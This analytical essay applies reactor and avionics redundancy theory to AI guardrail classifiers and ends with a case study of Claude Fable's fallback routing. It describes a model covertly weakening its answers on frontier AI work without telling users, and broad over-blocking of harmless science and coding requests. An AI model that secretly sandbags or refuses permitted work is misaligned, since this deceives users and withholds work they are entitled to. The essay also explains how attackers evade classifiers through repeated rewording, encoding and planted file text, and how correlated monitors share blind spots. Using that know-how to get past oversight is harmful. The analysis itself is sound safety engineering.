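These results depend on channels failing independently. But real channels may come from the same factory, and the same technician may set all four bistables to the wrong limit. Engineers often describe such common-cause failures with the beta factor, the share of a channel's failures that affect all the channels at once.

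Suppose beta is 10%. Each channel's 1% chance of failure then splits into a shared part of 0.1% and an independent part of 0.9%. No voting scheme protects against the shared part. For 2-out-of-3, the independent part adds about 3 × 0.009², or 0.024%, so the total chance of a missed trip is about 0.12% instead of 0.03%. For 2-out-of-4, the total is just over 0.1% instead of 0.0004%, about 250 times higher. Adding a fifth or a tenth channel would not bring it below 0.1%, because a shared failure would disable the extra channels too, so reducing what the channels share helps far more than adding channels.

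In *Reliability Study* (2001), Wierman, Beck and colleagues analysed records from real reactors between 1984 and 1998, covering protection systems built by the company Combustion Engineering. The study, prepared for the NRC, estimated that these systems would fail to shut down the reactor about seven times in a million demands. Common-cause failures made up about 99% of that figure, close to the 99.7% that the shared part makes up in the 2-out-of-4 example above.

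The researchers also calculated how much an operator pressing the manual shutdown button would reduce the overall failure probability, assuming that the operator fails once in 100 attempts. The reduction was between 13% and 78%, depending on the design. It would have been 99% if the button could make up for every failure of the automatic system. The actual reduction was probably smaller because the button relies on some of the same equipment as the automatic system. Pressing it cannot help if the control rods are stuck, for example.

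The General Design Criteria date from 1971, and their introduction in the eCFR still lists matters for which requirements are unfinished, including "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in protection systems.

### How industrial standards turn this into rules

The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes two standards that apply the same ideas outside nuclear power. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 covers plants such as refineries and chemical works. Both define four safety integrity levels. For a system that rarely has to act, level 1 allows failure in at most 1 in 10 demands, level 2 in 1 in 100, level 3 in 1 in 1,000, and level 4 in 1 in 10,000.

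To claim a level, a designer must calculate the probability of a missed trip for the whole system, from the sensors to the valves, including common-cause failures. These can raise the probability enough to lower the level. For the sensors alone, the 2-out-of-3 arrangement above would have a 0.03% probability of missing a trip if failures were independent, which meets level 3, but a beta factor of 10% would raise that to 0.12%, which meets only level 2.

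The standards also set a minimum hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of faults a system can have and still perform its safety function. For M-out-of-N voting, this is N − M. It is zero for 2-out-of-2, one for 1-out-of-2 and 2-out-of-3, and two for 2-out-of-4. For systems that rarely have to act, IEC 61511 generally requires a tolerance of at least one at level 3 and two at level 4, whatever the calculated probability of failure. This protects against failure data that prove too optimistic. IEC 61508 offers two routes, one that relies on failure data from equipment in use and one that takes account of how many of a component's failures are harmless or detectable.

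Since designers seldom have enough data to measure beta, IEC 61508 includes a scoring method for estimating it. Designers gain points for separating channels physically, using different technologies, keeping the design simple and investigating past failures. The score gives a beta between 1% and 10% for sensors and between 0.5% and 5% for logic units. Designers then multiply this by a factor for the voting scheme, such as 1.5 for 2-out-of-3 or 0.6 for 2-out-of-4. The factor accounts for shared causes that disable only two channels, which is enough to defeat 2-out-of-3 but not 2-out-of-4. The simple beta model covers only shared causes that disable every channel.

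Fault tolerance, like the nuclear criterion, concerns missed trips. IEC 61511 addresses false trips separately, by requiring each safety function's specification to state the highest acceptable rate.

### Diversity as a design rule

Diversity means building channels on different principles, data or designs so they are less likely to fail together. IEC 61508 assigns diverse channels a lower beta. US nuclear rules require diversity more directly. Criterion 22 requires designers to use different functions, components or principles of operation "to the extent practical". Criterion 26 requires two independent ways of controlling the chain reaction, only one of which has to use control rods. In case the reactor fails to trip, 10 CFR 50.62 requires pressurised water reactors to have equipment, different from the normal trip system, that stops the turbine and starts an emergency supply of cooling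 water.

Diversity of measured quantity means that one accident should set off several kinds of trip. If the reactor overheats, for instance, trips based on pressure and temperature might both act. But different trips can share inputs. The NRC manual describes an "overtemperature" trip that continually recalculates its own limit, partly from pressure readings. Those readings come from the same four transmitters that drive the high-pressure and low-pressure trips, so a fault common to all four transmitters could affect all three trips.

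Diversity of equipment has become more important as plants replace analog electronics with software. Four copies of one program contain the same bugs, and the same input can trigger a bug in all four at once. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, warns that digital systems can improve reliability but can also introduce systematic failures of this kind, which designers of the most important safety systems must control or eliminate (NEI, 2021). Experiments have found that even separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

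### Which assumptions carry over to AI classifiers

An operator of an AI guardrail can apply the single-failure criterion almost unchanged, by assuming each detector in turn is wrong and checking what happens. The probabilities in the table are harder to apply to AI guardrails because they depend on conditions that reactors mostly meet but AI classifiers often don't.

Reactor engineers know roughly how often their components fail. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) analysed Westinghouse protection systems over 12 years. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, for two proposed reactors in Texas, commits to proven technology so that there will be enough failure history to support the reliability goals. AI companies replace their models far more often than reactor operators replace their equipment. A classifier's error rate also depends on who is using it, as the tests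 with chemistry questions showed. A technician can feed a test signal into a pressure channel and know the right answer, but nobody has a complete list of the harmful requests a classifier should catch.

A second detector also helps less if its errors are correlated with the first's. If both detectors have error rate p and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both are wrong is p² + r × p(1 − p). When errors are rare, r plays nearly the same role as beta. Suppose two classifiers each miss 1% of harmful requests, and their errors have the correlation of 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues found between model judges. Both would then miss 0.22% of harmful requests, 22 times as many as if their errors were independent. The figure for an actual guardrail could be higher or lower.

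A reactor also has a defined safe state, with the rods in the core and the decay heat under control. Criterion 23 requires the protection system to fail into a safe state, or another state the designer can show is acceptable, when it loses power or faces extreme conditions. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent may be a refusal, which is reasonable when the request concerns nerve gas but less clearly safe when someone asks what to do about an overdose. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may be worse than letting it finish. These guardrails resemble the relief valve more than the control rods, since acting wrongly and failing to act can both do harm. The operator therefore has to decide how much of each error to accept before choosing a voting rule.

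The largest difference is that someone who wants a harmful answer can keep rewording a request until it gets past the guardrail. A reactor's transmitters fail regardless of what anyone wants, so it makes sense to give their failures a probability. Suppose a 2-out-of-3 guardrail has a 0.03% chance of missing a harmful request, and each new wording is an independent attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 26%. With a beta factor of 10%, it is about 71%. These figures assume an attacker who rewords at random. One who learns from each refusal would need fewer attempts, and could look for the weaknesses that the detectors share.

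## When redundant signals fail together

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack vanes, and the original MCAS used only one at a time. Airbus airliners have three, and their flight computers compare all of them. This comparison failed on two Airbus flights in October and November 2008. One faulty unit out of three made an A330 dive over the Indian Ocean. Two sensors on an A320 froze at the same angle near Perpignan, France, and the computers kept using them although a third sensor still worked.

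### Qantas 72: one faulty unit out of three

Qantas flight 72 left Singapore for Perth on October 7, 2008, with 315 people on board. The aircraft had three data units, each processing readings from its own sensors and passing them to the flight computers. During cruise, one unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, for everything it measured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) concluded in *In-flight upset* (2011) that the unit had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. The unit marked the false angle readings as valid.

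Two minutes later the nose dropped abruptly, throwing almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A milder dive followed within three minutes.

For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three units' values, which one wild reading can't move far. Airbus made an exception for the angle of attack because one sensor was on the left of the fuselage and the other two were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, both right-hand sensors could be wrong by a similar amount, making the median wrong too. To guard against this shared error, the designers had the computers average the readings from the left sensor and one of the right ones.

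According to the ATSB, the computers checked the two readings in this average against the median of all three. If either strayed too far, they ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a reading stayed too far off for more than one second, they rejected its data unit for the rest of the flight. After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next average without comparing it with the median.

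This method handled a single short spike or a lasting error, but it failed if a second short spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended. Airbus reproduced the dive in a simulation where the left sensor's value jumped to 50.6 degrees while the right sensor read 2.3. The average was about 26 degrees, which would mean a stall, so the computers pushed the nose down. The pilots' controls had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The median would have stayed near 2.3 degrees.

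The scheme relied on false readings either vanishing quickly or lasting long enough for the computers to reject them. The faulty unit's errors kept coming back instead.

As a further safeguard, each computer had two halves that did the same calculations and compared results. Different teams had written the software for each half from the same specification. Both halves accepted the spike because the weakness was in the method both teams had been told to program. The halves read the sensors at slightly different moments, and the resulting mismatch took the first computer off the elevators, but only after the dive had begun. The computer that replaced it ran identical software and commanded the second dive.

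The ATSB knew of no other such dive in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. Airbus has since redesigned the method. According to the ATSB, wrong data from any one unit cannot affect the new version.

While developing the aircraft, Airbus had also considered what would happen if two angle readings went wrong at the same time by similar amounts. The computers would reject the correct reading and average the two wrong ones. Airbus judged a simultaneous failure of two units "extremely improbable", the standard required for failures that would be catastrophic.

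### Perpignan: two frozen sensors and a working one

On November 27, 2008, an A320 that XL Airways Germany had leased from Air New Zealand took off from Perpignan for checks before going back to its owner. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. Water got into the two that served the captain's and the co-pilot's instruments, but the standby sensor kept working. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the water froze soon after the aircraft reached 32,000 feet, and both affected sensors stuck at about 4 degrees, a normal angle for cruising.

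The computers gave no warning. The BEA, the French agency that investigated, attributed this to two of the three sensors sticking at almost the same time and the same angle, in findings that the pilot James Albright reproduces at length. If only one sensor had stuck, its reading would have differed from the other two.

In one planned check, the captain was supposed to slow the A320 until its stall protection acted. Airbus's manual for such flights specifies 14,000 feet for this check. The crew had already had to shorten the programme because, as the BEA's *Information Sheet I* explains, they could not fly it in general airspace, and they improvised the check at about 3,000 feet. As the aircraft slowed, its real angle of attack rose, but the frozen sensors still read about 4 degrees and the protection never acted. The minimum speeds on the crew's displays were also too low, because the computers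 calculated them from the same sensors.

At 99 knots, the standby sensor set off the stall warning. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down, but the automatic trim had already moved the stabiliser fully nose-up, and nobody moved it back. The aircraft hit the sea 62 seconds after the first warning, killing all seven people on board. The BEA blamed the improvised check as well as the sensors. A crew at 14,000 feet would have had much more height to recover.

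In November 2014, two sensors froze on an A321, a longer version of the A320, as it climbed out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. The BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), by Germany's air accident investigators, describes how the computers vote. They average the three readings and reject any that is too far from the average. They use only the captain's and co-pilot's sensors to control the aircraft, unless they have rejected one of those two. Suppose two frozen sensors read 4 degrees while the true angle is 16. The average is 8, so the working sensor is 8 degrees away from it and each frozen one only 4. The rule singles out whichever sensor disagrees with the other two, even if that sensor is right.

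On the A321, the frozen reading was about 4.5 degrees. The stall protection acts at a lower angle as the aircraft flies faster, and when that angle fell below the frozen reading, the protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute, until the commander pulled the stick all the way back. The computers then rejected the standby sensor, the only one that worked. That sensor also appeared in a fault message, and technicians on the ground first suggested switching off its data unit, but this had no effect. After looking at all three readings, they suspected the other two sensors. The crew switched off the data unit for one of them, which disabled the protection, and the aircraft flew normally again almost an hour after the dive.

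The same kind of fault caused a missed trip at Perpignan and a false trip near Bilbao. Two-out-of-three voting protects against both errors only when no more than one channel is wrong. A US Department of Transportation rule now requires A320-family aircraft to have flight computers that better detect blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

The Perpignan aircraft did produce one signal that exposed the fault. One of its computers estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another subtracted the fuel burned from the takeoff weight. With the sensors frozen, the two estimates drifted apart, and a cockpit display showed a message telling the crew to check the weight, which they did not notice. Because ice could not affect the fuel calculation, comparing the estimates revealed a fault that comparing the three identical sensors had missed.

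### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers can reasonably expect hardware to fail independently when parts wear out. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that software may not, because programs fail through design mistakes. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version, or multi-version, programming, in which separate teams write versions of a program from one specification and the versions vote. The aim was to avoid running copies with the same bugs.

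The method depends on the versions making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities worked separately to write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers ran all 27 on a million test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

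The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. But on 1,255 cases, more than one program failed, and on two of these, eight failed together. If the failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on only about 130 cases.

Separately written programs can fail together even when the programmers have no contact and make no identical mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are tricky, and every program fails at random on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs, and two programs fail together on 1% × 10% × 10%, or one input in 10,000. That is 100 times as often as if failures were spread evenly across all inputs, when two programs would fail together on one input in a million.

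Supporters of multi-version programming objected that the experiment had not been as rigorous as the method requires. They thought a more carefully checked specification, stricter separation of the teams and more thorough testing before the vote would have removed many of the shared faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of describing their work inaccurately. The experiment had examined only whether failures were statistically independent.

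The faults give the critics little support. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to the programmers' mistakes. They concluded that small changes in development, such as using a different programming language for each program, would not have prevented many of the joint failures.

Voting can help even when failures overlap, and the experiment's figures support this. The average single program failed on 700 cases in a million. In a group of three programs picked at random from the 27, two or more would have failed on about 37 cases in a million, so voting would have cut failures by a factor of 19. Anyone who assumed that failures were independent would have expected the group to fail about once in a million cases, a reduction by a factor of several hundred.

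Testing can rarely settle whether redundant signals fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. Showing that a single program fails less than once in a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years of running it. If two versions failed independently, each would need to fail only about once in 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, for the pair to meet that target. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates either, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

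### Do language models make the same mistakes?

For a long time, cost was the main obstacle to writing several versions of a program. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to experiment with many implementations of one specification. It is just as easy to ask several models to judge the same request. Here too, whether this makes a guardrail more reliable depends on how much the models' errors overlap.

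*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses three datasets. The two larger ones come from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions: Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, and one run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. Helm's questions have three wrong answers each, so models choosing among these at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

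Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

They then estimated how much each shared feature adds to the agreement. On Hugging Face, having the same developer added about 7 percentage points and having the same base architecture about 8. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. For two Helm models from different developers, the estimates give 60% agreement if both have average accuracy and 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. An operator who picks the most accurate models will therefore tend to pick models that share wrong answers, even if they come from different companies.

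Part of this may come from the questions. Good models mostly miss hard questions, and a hard question may have one especially tempting wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth than others.

In the third data set, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. The researchers simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, but the result suggests that someone whose writing sets off one company's classifier may have trouble with other companies' classifiers too.

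Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure starts with how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong, and removes the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

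Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would share a wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, the measure is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. Zero means they agree no more than they would if their errors were independent, and one means their answers are identical. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can detect near-agreement even when the models choose different answers.

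A guardrail classifier that only decides whether to trip can be wrong about a given request in only one way. When two such classifiers are both wrong, they always agree, so the share of matching wrong answers is 100% for any pair and can't be used to tell pairs apart. Goel and colleagues' formula still works here, and for two detectors with the same error rate it gives exactly the correlation r used earlier to calculate how often both are wrong.

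Shared errors also distort the tests operators use to find errors. When one model grades another, it accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated models more accurate than itself. Goel and colleagues likewise found that judges favour models similar to themselves. An operator who has one language model check another's decisions to block or allow requests may therefore miss the mistakes the two models share.

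### What overlap does to a majority vote

Suppose three models each judge 10% of requests wrongly, and the guardrail follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the formula for 2-out-of-3 voting gives the share of wrong decisions:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Now suppose that all three models get the same 45 of every 1,000 requests wrong. Each model also gets another 55 wrong, independently of the others, so its error rate is still 10%. The majority is wrong on the 45 shared errors and on about nine other requests where two models both err by chance, for a total of 54 in 1,000, or 5.4%. The correlation between any two models' errors is 0.42, the same as Hossain and colleagues found between leading models from different companies.

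| | Independent errors | 45 shared errors per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 4.7% |

As with the beta factor in reactors, extra models cannot bring the error rate below the shared part, here 4.5%.

The correlations between pairs of models do not fully determine how often the majority vote is wrong. Suppose models A and B are both wrong on 50 requests, B and C on another 50, and A and C on another 50. Each model is still wrong on 100 requests in 1,000, and the correlation between any two is 0.44, hardly higher than before. But the majority is now wrong on 150 requests, so the vote does worse than any one model. Real errors are unlikely to fall into such a neat pattern, but an operator should still measure the error rate of the vote itself rather than infer it from the correlations.

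### What reduces the overlap

As with appeals, new information seems the most promising remedy. At Perpignan, it came from the fuel calculation. For a chatbot, it can come from the model's answer. An encoded request may look harmless to every classifier that reads it, while the answer contains the dangerous instructions in plain words. This doesn't help if the answer is also encoded. For an agent, a record of the files it changed gives information that its own description of the task may leave out.

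Shared training data can create the same problem as a shared specification. If two classifiers learn from the same labelled examples, and the labellers marked most questions about poisons as harmful, both will probably block toxicologists. Training them on separate examples, labelled by different people, should remove some of these shared errors. This will not help if both groups followed the same mistaken written policy, just as separate programming teams could not correct the method they were given for the A330.

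Combining different kinds of detector may also help, such as a classifier that reads text and a probe that reads the model's internal activity. Replacing one language model with another company's is a smaller change, and the leaderboard results suggest it helps little. A human reviewer reasons in an entirely different way, but text that is deceptive enough can still fool both the reviewer and the classifier.

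Making models' errors more independent does not always make up for lower accuracy. Three models that are each wrong 20% of the time, with fully independent errors, produce a majority that is wrong 10.4% of the time. That is slightly worse than one model with a 10% error rate, and almost twice the error rate of the three overlapping models in the table. Similarly, in the hiring simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, firms as a group hired the best applicants when each used a recent model from a different company, although these models' errors overlapped more than those of models picked at random.

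An operator can check whether two detectors fail together by running both on the same labelled requests and counting the ones both get wrong. Suppose each detector misses 10 out of 1,000 harmful requests. If the misses were independent, the expected number of shared misses would be 0.1, and the chance of two or more would be only about 1 in 200. Even two shared misses would therefore be good evidence that the detectors fail together. People should label the requests, since a language model might make the same mistakes as the detectors.

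## Claude Fable and Codex: sending flagged users to a weaker model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new language model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some guardrails removed, went to a small group of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that detect a few dangerous subjects. When a classifier triggers, an older and less capable model usually answers instead. OpenAI had begun doing something similar in February with Codex, its coding agent. A user flagged by mistake still gets an answer, but how mild this response is depends on how often it happens and whether the user finds out.

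### What happens when a Fable classifier fires

Anthropic runs the classifiers on every request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the rules for Fable 5.2, the current version:

| Subject | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Exploits, malware, attack tools | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Virology, toxicology, drug design | Opus 5 answers |
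| Development of frontier language models | Systems for training on many computers, design of AI chips | Opus 5 answers |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Attempts to expose its hidden thinking | No model answers |

"Dual-use" means the same knowledge can help both a researcher and an attacker. The last rule is a defence against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's output. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, requests that looked like distillation also fell back to Opus 4.8.

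In Anthropic's own apps, the software sends the flagged request to the Opus model within the same conversation. The user sees a notice and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Anthropic suggests editing the original request first, because it is still part of the conversation and may trigger the classifier again. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Developers who call Fable through Anthropic's API get a refusal for flagged requests unless they have set up a fallback.

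The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results, material from connected services and its memory of earlier conversations. Suppose someone asks Fable to summarise a folder of news articles, one of which explains how a piece of malware spread. The request is innocent, but the article may trigger the cybersecurity classifier. Rewording the request may not help, because the triggering text is in a file somebody else wrote. An outsider could also plant such text.

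The Opus models also have classifiers, so a rerouted request can be flagged again. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar arrangement among the Opus models, in which Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 for dual-use biology and to Opus 4.8 for riskier cybersecurity requests.

### How many signals stand behind a switch

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a biology request goes to Opus when a classifier flags it. The post describes no second check that could overrule the classifier before the switch, so on this description one wrong flag is enough to send a harmless request to Opus. A classifier may combine several detectors, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ does, but Anthropic doesn't say in the launch announcement, the help pages or the biology post whether Fable uses that design or what scores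 trigger its classifiers.

If a harmful request looks innocent enough to get past the classifiers, they may still react to the model's reply. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also trains the model to decline dangerous requests and analyses patterns of misuse afterwards. It keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. This later analysis can't undo an answer already given, but it may help Anthropic stop further attempts.

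A single mistaken signal thus seems to be enough for Fable's guardrail to flag a harmless request, although Anthropic has tried to avoid relying on a single signal to catch harmful ones. Any of these layers can stop a request, but none can clear one that another layer has flagged. Opus, the fallback model, answers the flagged request without checking whether the flag was right.

Anthropic says it is "factoring in a range of account trust signals" to reduce false positives on Opus 5 and 5.5. It doesn't explain what these signals are, but a record of past account use would provide evidence that the text of a single request can't.

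### How often Fable falls back

At launch, Anthropic reported that the guardrails flagged less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct flags, but a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took it for a false positive rate of roughly 5%. The practitioner also reported that the guardrails flagged far more in tests of legitimate security work, often over ordinary terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw.

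The rate is measured by session, and a session with many requests counts even if only one of them trips the guardrail. If every session had 20 requests and trips occurred independently, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. In practice, trips are concentrated among people who work on the covered subjects, so most users will see a rate far from the average.

Anthropic expected the safeguard covering frontier model development to affect about 0.03% of traffic, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). This isn't directly comparable with the 5%, which is a share of sessions. The estimate was also for the first version of the safeguard, which Anthropic replaced within days.

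Independent testers triggered the guardrail far more often, because their exams contain many science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, collects their results. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. The evaluators who run Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, reported refusals on about 35% of its tasks.

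Another company, Vals AI, scored Fable twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score hardly changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took Fable from second place to 94th. The 37.6-point difference is the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus answered correctly, so the guardrail must have flagged more than a third of the exam.

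These trips were false in the sense that someone taking a science exam isn't trying to build a weapon, but the classifiers were working correctly. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology and most chemistry at launch, and a classifier that accurately applies such a broad policy will stop many harmless people. Better engineering can't remove these trips unless the policy changes too.

The GPQA result also shows how much fallback can limit the harm when a guardrail trips, since a user who accepted Opus's answers would have lost little. The loss may be greater on harder work. In Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable handled alone and 17.6% on tasks that involved fallback to Opus. The two groups contained different tasks, though, so the change of model may not explain the whole gap.

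In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It also asked experts inside and outside the company for comments and produced new training data from the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results should now mostly reach Fable, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. If the new classifier catches every harmful request that the old one caught, at least 85% of the old fallbacks were unnecessary. The figure covers only biology, so the fallback rate across all subjects may have fallen by much less.

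In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic first made its safeguards stricter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, into writing code that showed how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable and Mythos on June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. When Fable returned on July 1, it had a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

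Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with new safeguards for business customers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). For version 5.2, Anthropic still tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity. It doesn't charge users if the cybersecurity classifier stops a request before the model has written anything. It does charge for refusals in the other three categories, where it says its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026, though it doesn't publish those rates.

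### The safeguard that users could not see

The first safeguard on frontier-model development worked differently from the others. Goldman reported that Anthropic had disclosed, in a paragraph of the 319-page document it published with the model, that Fable would limit its own effectiveness when it detected such work. The limit was "not visible to the user", so someone who asked for help with the infrastructure for training a large model could receive a deliberately weakened answer and have no way of knowing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, describes this as a silent switch to a weaker model, but the wording Goldman quotes suggests that Fable itself kept answering.

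Anthropic gave different reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. In its *System Card* (2026, since revised), Anthropic explains that it worries about speeding up other developers who may build equally dangerous systems without matching safeguards. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it also wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reproduces the company's reasons for secrecy. A visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release it quickly and expect very few false positives.

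This reasoning has some merit, because a person who sees a refusal knows to reword the request, whereas a person who receives a plausible but poor answer may give up. But the secrecy does the most harm to people the classifier flags by mistake. An engineer might build on the weakened answer, find that the program runs slowly and spend days looking for their own error. Users also wouldn't report mistaken flags, because they wouldn't know about them. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to refine its classifiers, so secrecy would have cut off one of its sources of information about mistaken flags.

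Critics objected to the secrecy and the restriction. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy lent support to people who think AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which he thought would increase the imbalance of power without slowing progress at the frontier.

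The day after the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests now go to an Opus model and the user sees a notice, as with flagged biology requests. This addressed the objection to secrecy but not Howard's objection. Willison wrote that it would have been much better to drop the category altogether. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which fits its claim that a visible safeguard needs a broader target.

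Even a visible switch can be easy to miss. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded the change of model in a separate log entry, not in the text of the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

### When a deliberately broad trigger is worthwhile

Anthropic sets its classifiers to trip on some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this band a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic has published a detailed policy for cybersecurity requests. The classifiers should always trip on prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and on high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits or testing a company's defences by breaking in. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning systems that anyone can reach, often pass, but the classifiers block a large fraction of them. Debugging and other benign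 work should pass, and Anthropic attributes any trips there to the safety margin.

Anthropic defends the margin by saying that classifiers make mistakes, so a boundary set well within the range of harmless requests will let fewer harmful ones through. Many methods of evading a classifier also get a user only slightly past the boundary, where requests are probably still harmless. The company adds that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed Fable by weeks or months.

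A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, given the signal. Let F be the cost of a false trip and M the cost of a missed one. Tripping costs (1 − p) × F on average, because it does damage only if the request was harmless. Letting the request through costs p × M on average. Tripping is therefore the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

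p > F / (F + M).

Suppose that getting Opus instead of Fable costs a harmless user $1 in lost time. Suppose also that if Fable answered harmful biology requests, one in 100,000 would lead to an attack that causes $1 billion of damage and that Opus could not have made possible. M is then $10,000, and the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The guardrail would do more good than harm even if 8,999 of every 9,000 trips were false. If it banned users instead, at a cost of $1,000 to each harmless one, the threshold would be about 9%, so a flag that justifies a fallback can be far too weak to justify a ban.

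In this formula, p is the share of requests with a given classifier score that are harmful. When harmful requests are rare, p may be far lower than the score itself.

With costs this lopsided, the argument can also justify too much blocking. If one biology request in 10,000 is harmful, the average biology request already reaches the threshold, and the operator might as well block the whole subject without using a classifier. Anthropic did nearly that at launch. But if M were $1,000 instead of $10,000, the threshold would rise to about 0.1%, and doing so would cost ten times as much as it saved. Nobody can estimate the harm from a rare attack to within a factor of ten, so the formula can't settle the decision, though it shows what the decision depends on.

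M should also include only the harm that the guardrail prevents. When Anthropic tested the Amazon report's technique on other models, several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Blocking Fable from doing this prevents almost no harm, so by the formula it justifies hardly any false trips. Anthropic blocked it anyway and accepted more interruptions to ordinary debugging. It may have feared that someone would extend the technique, but the export controls had also just taken its two best models off the market. A missed trip can do the company great harm even when it does the public little.

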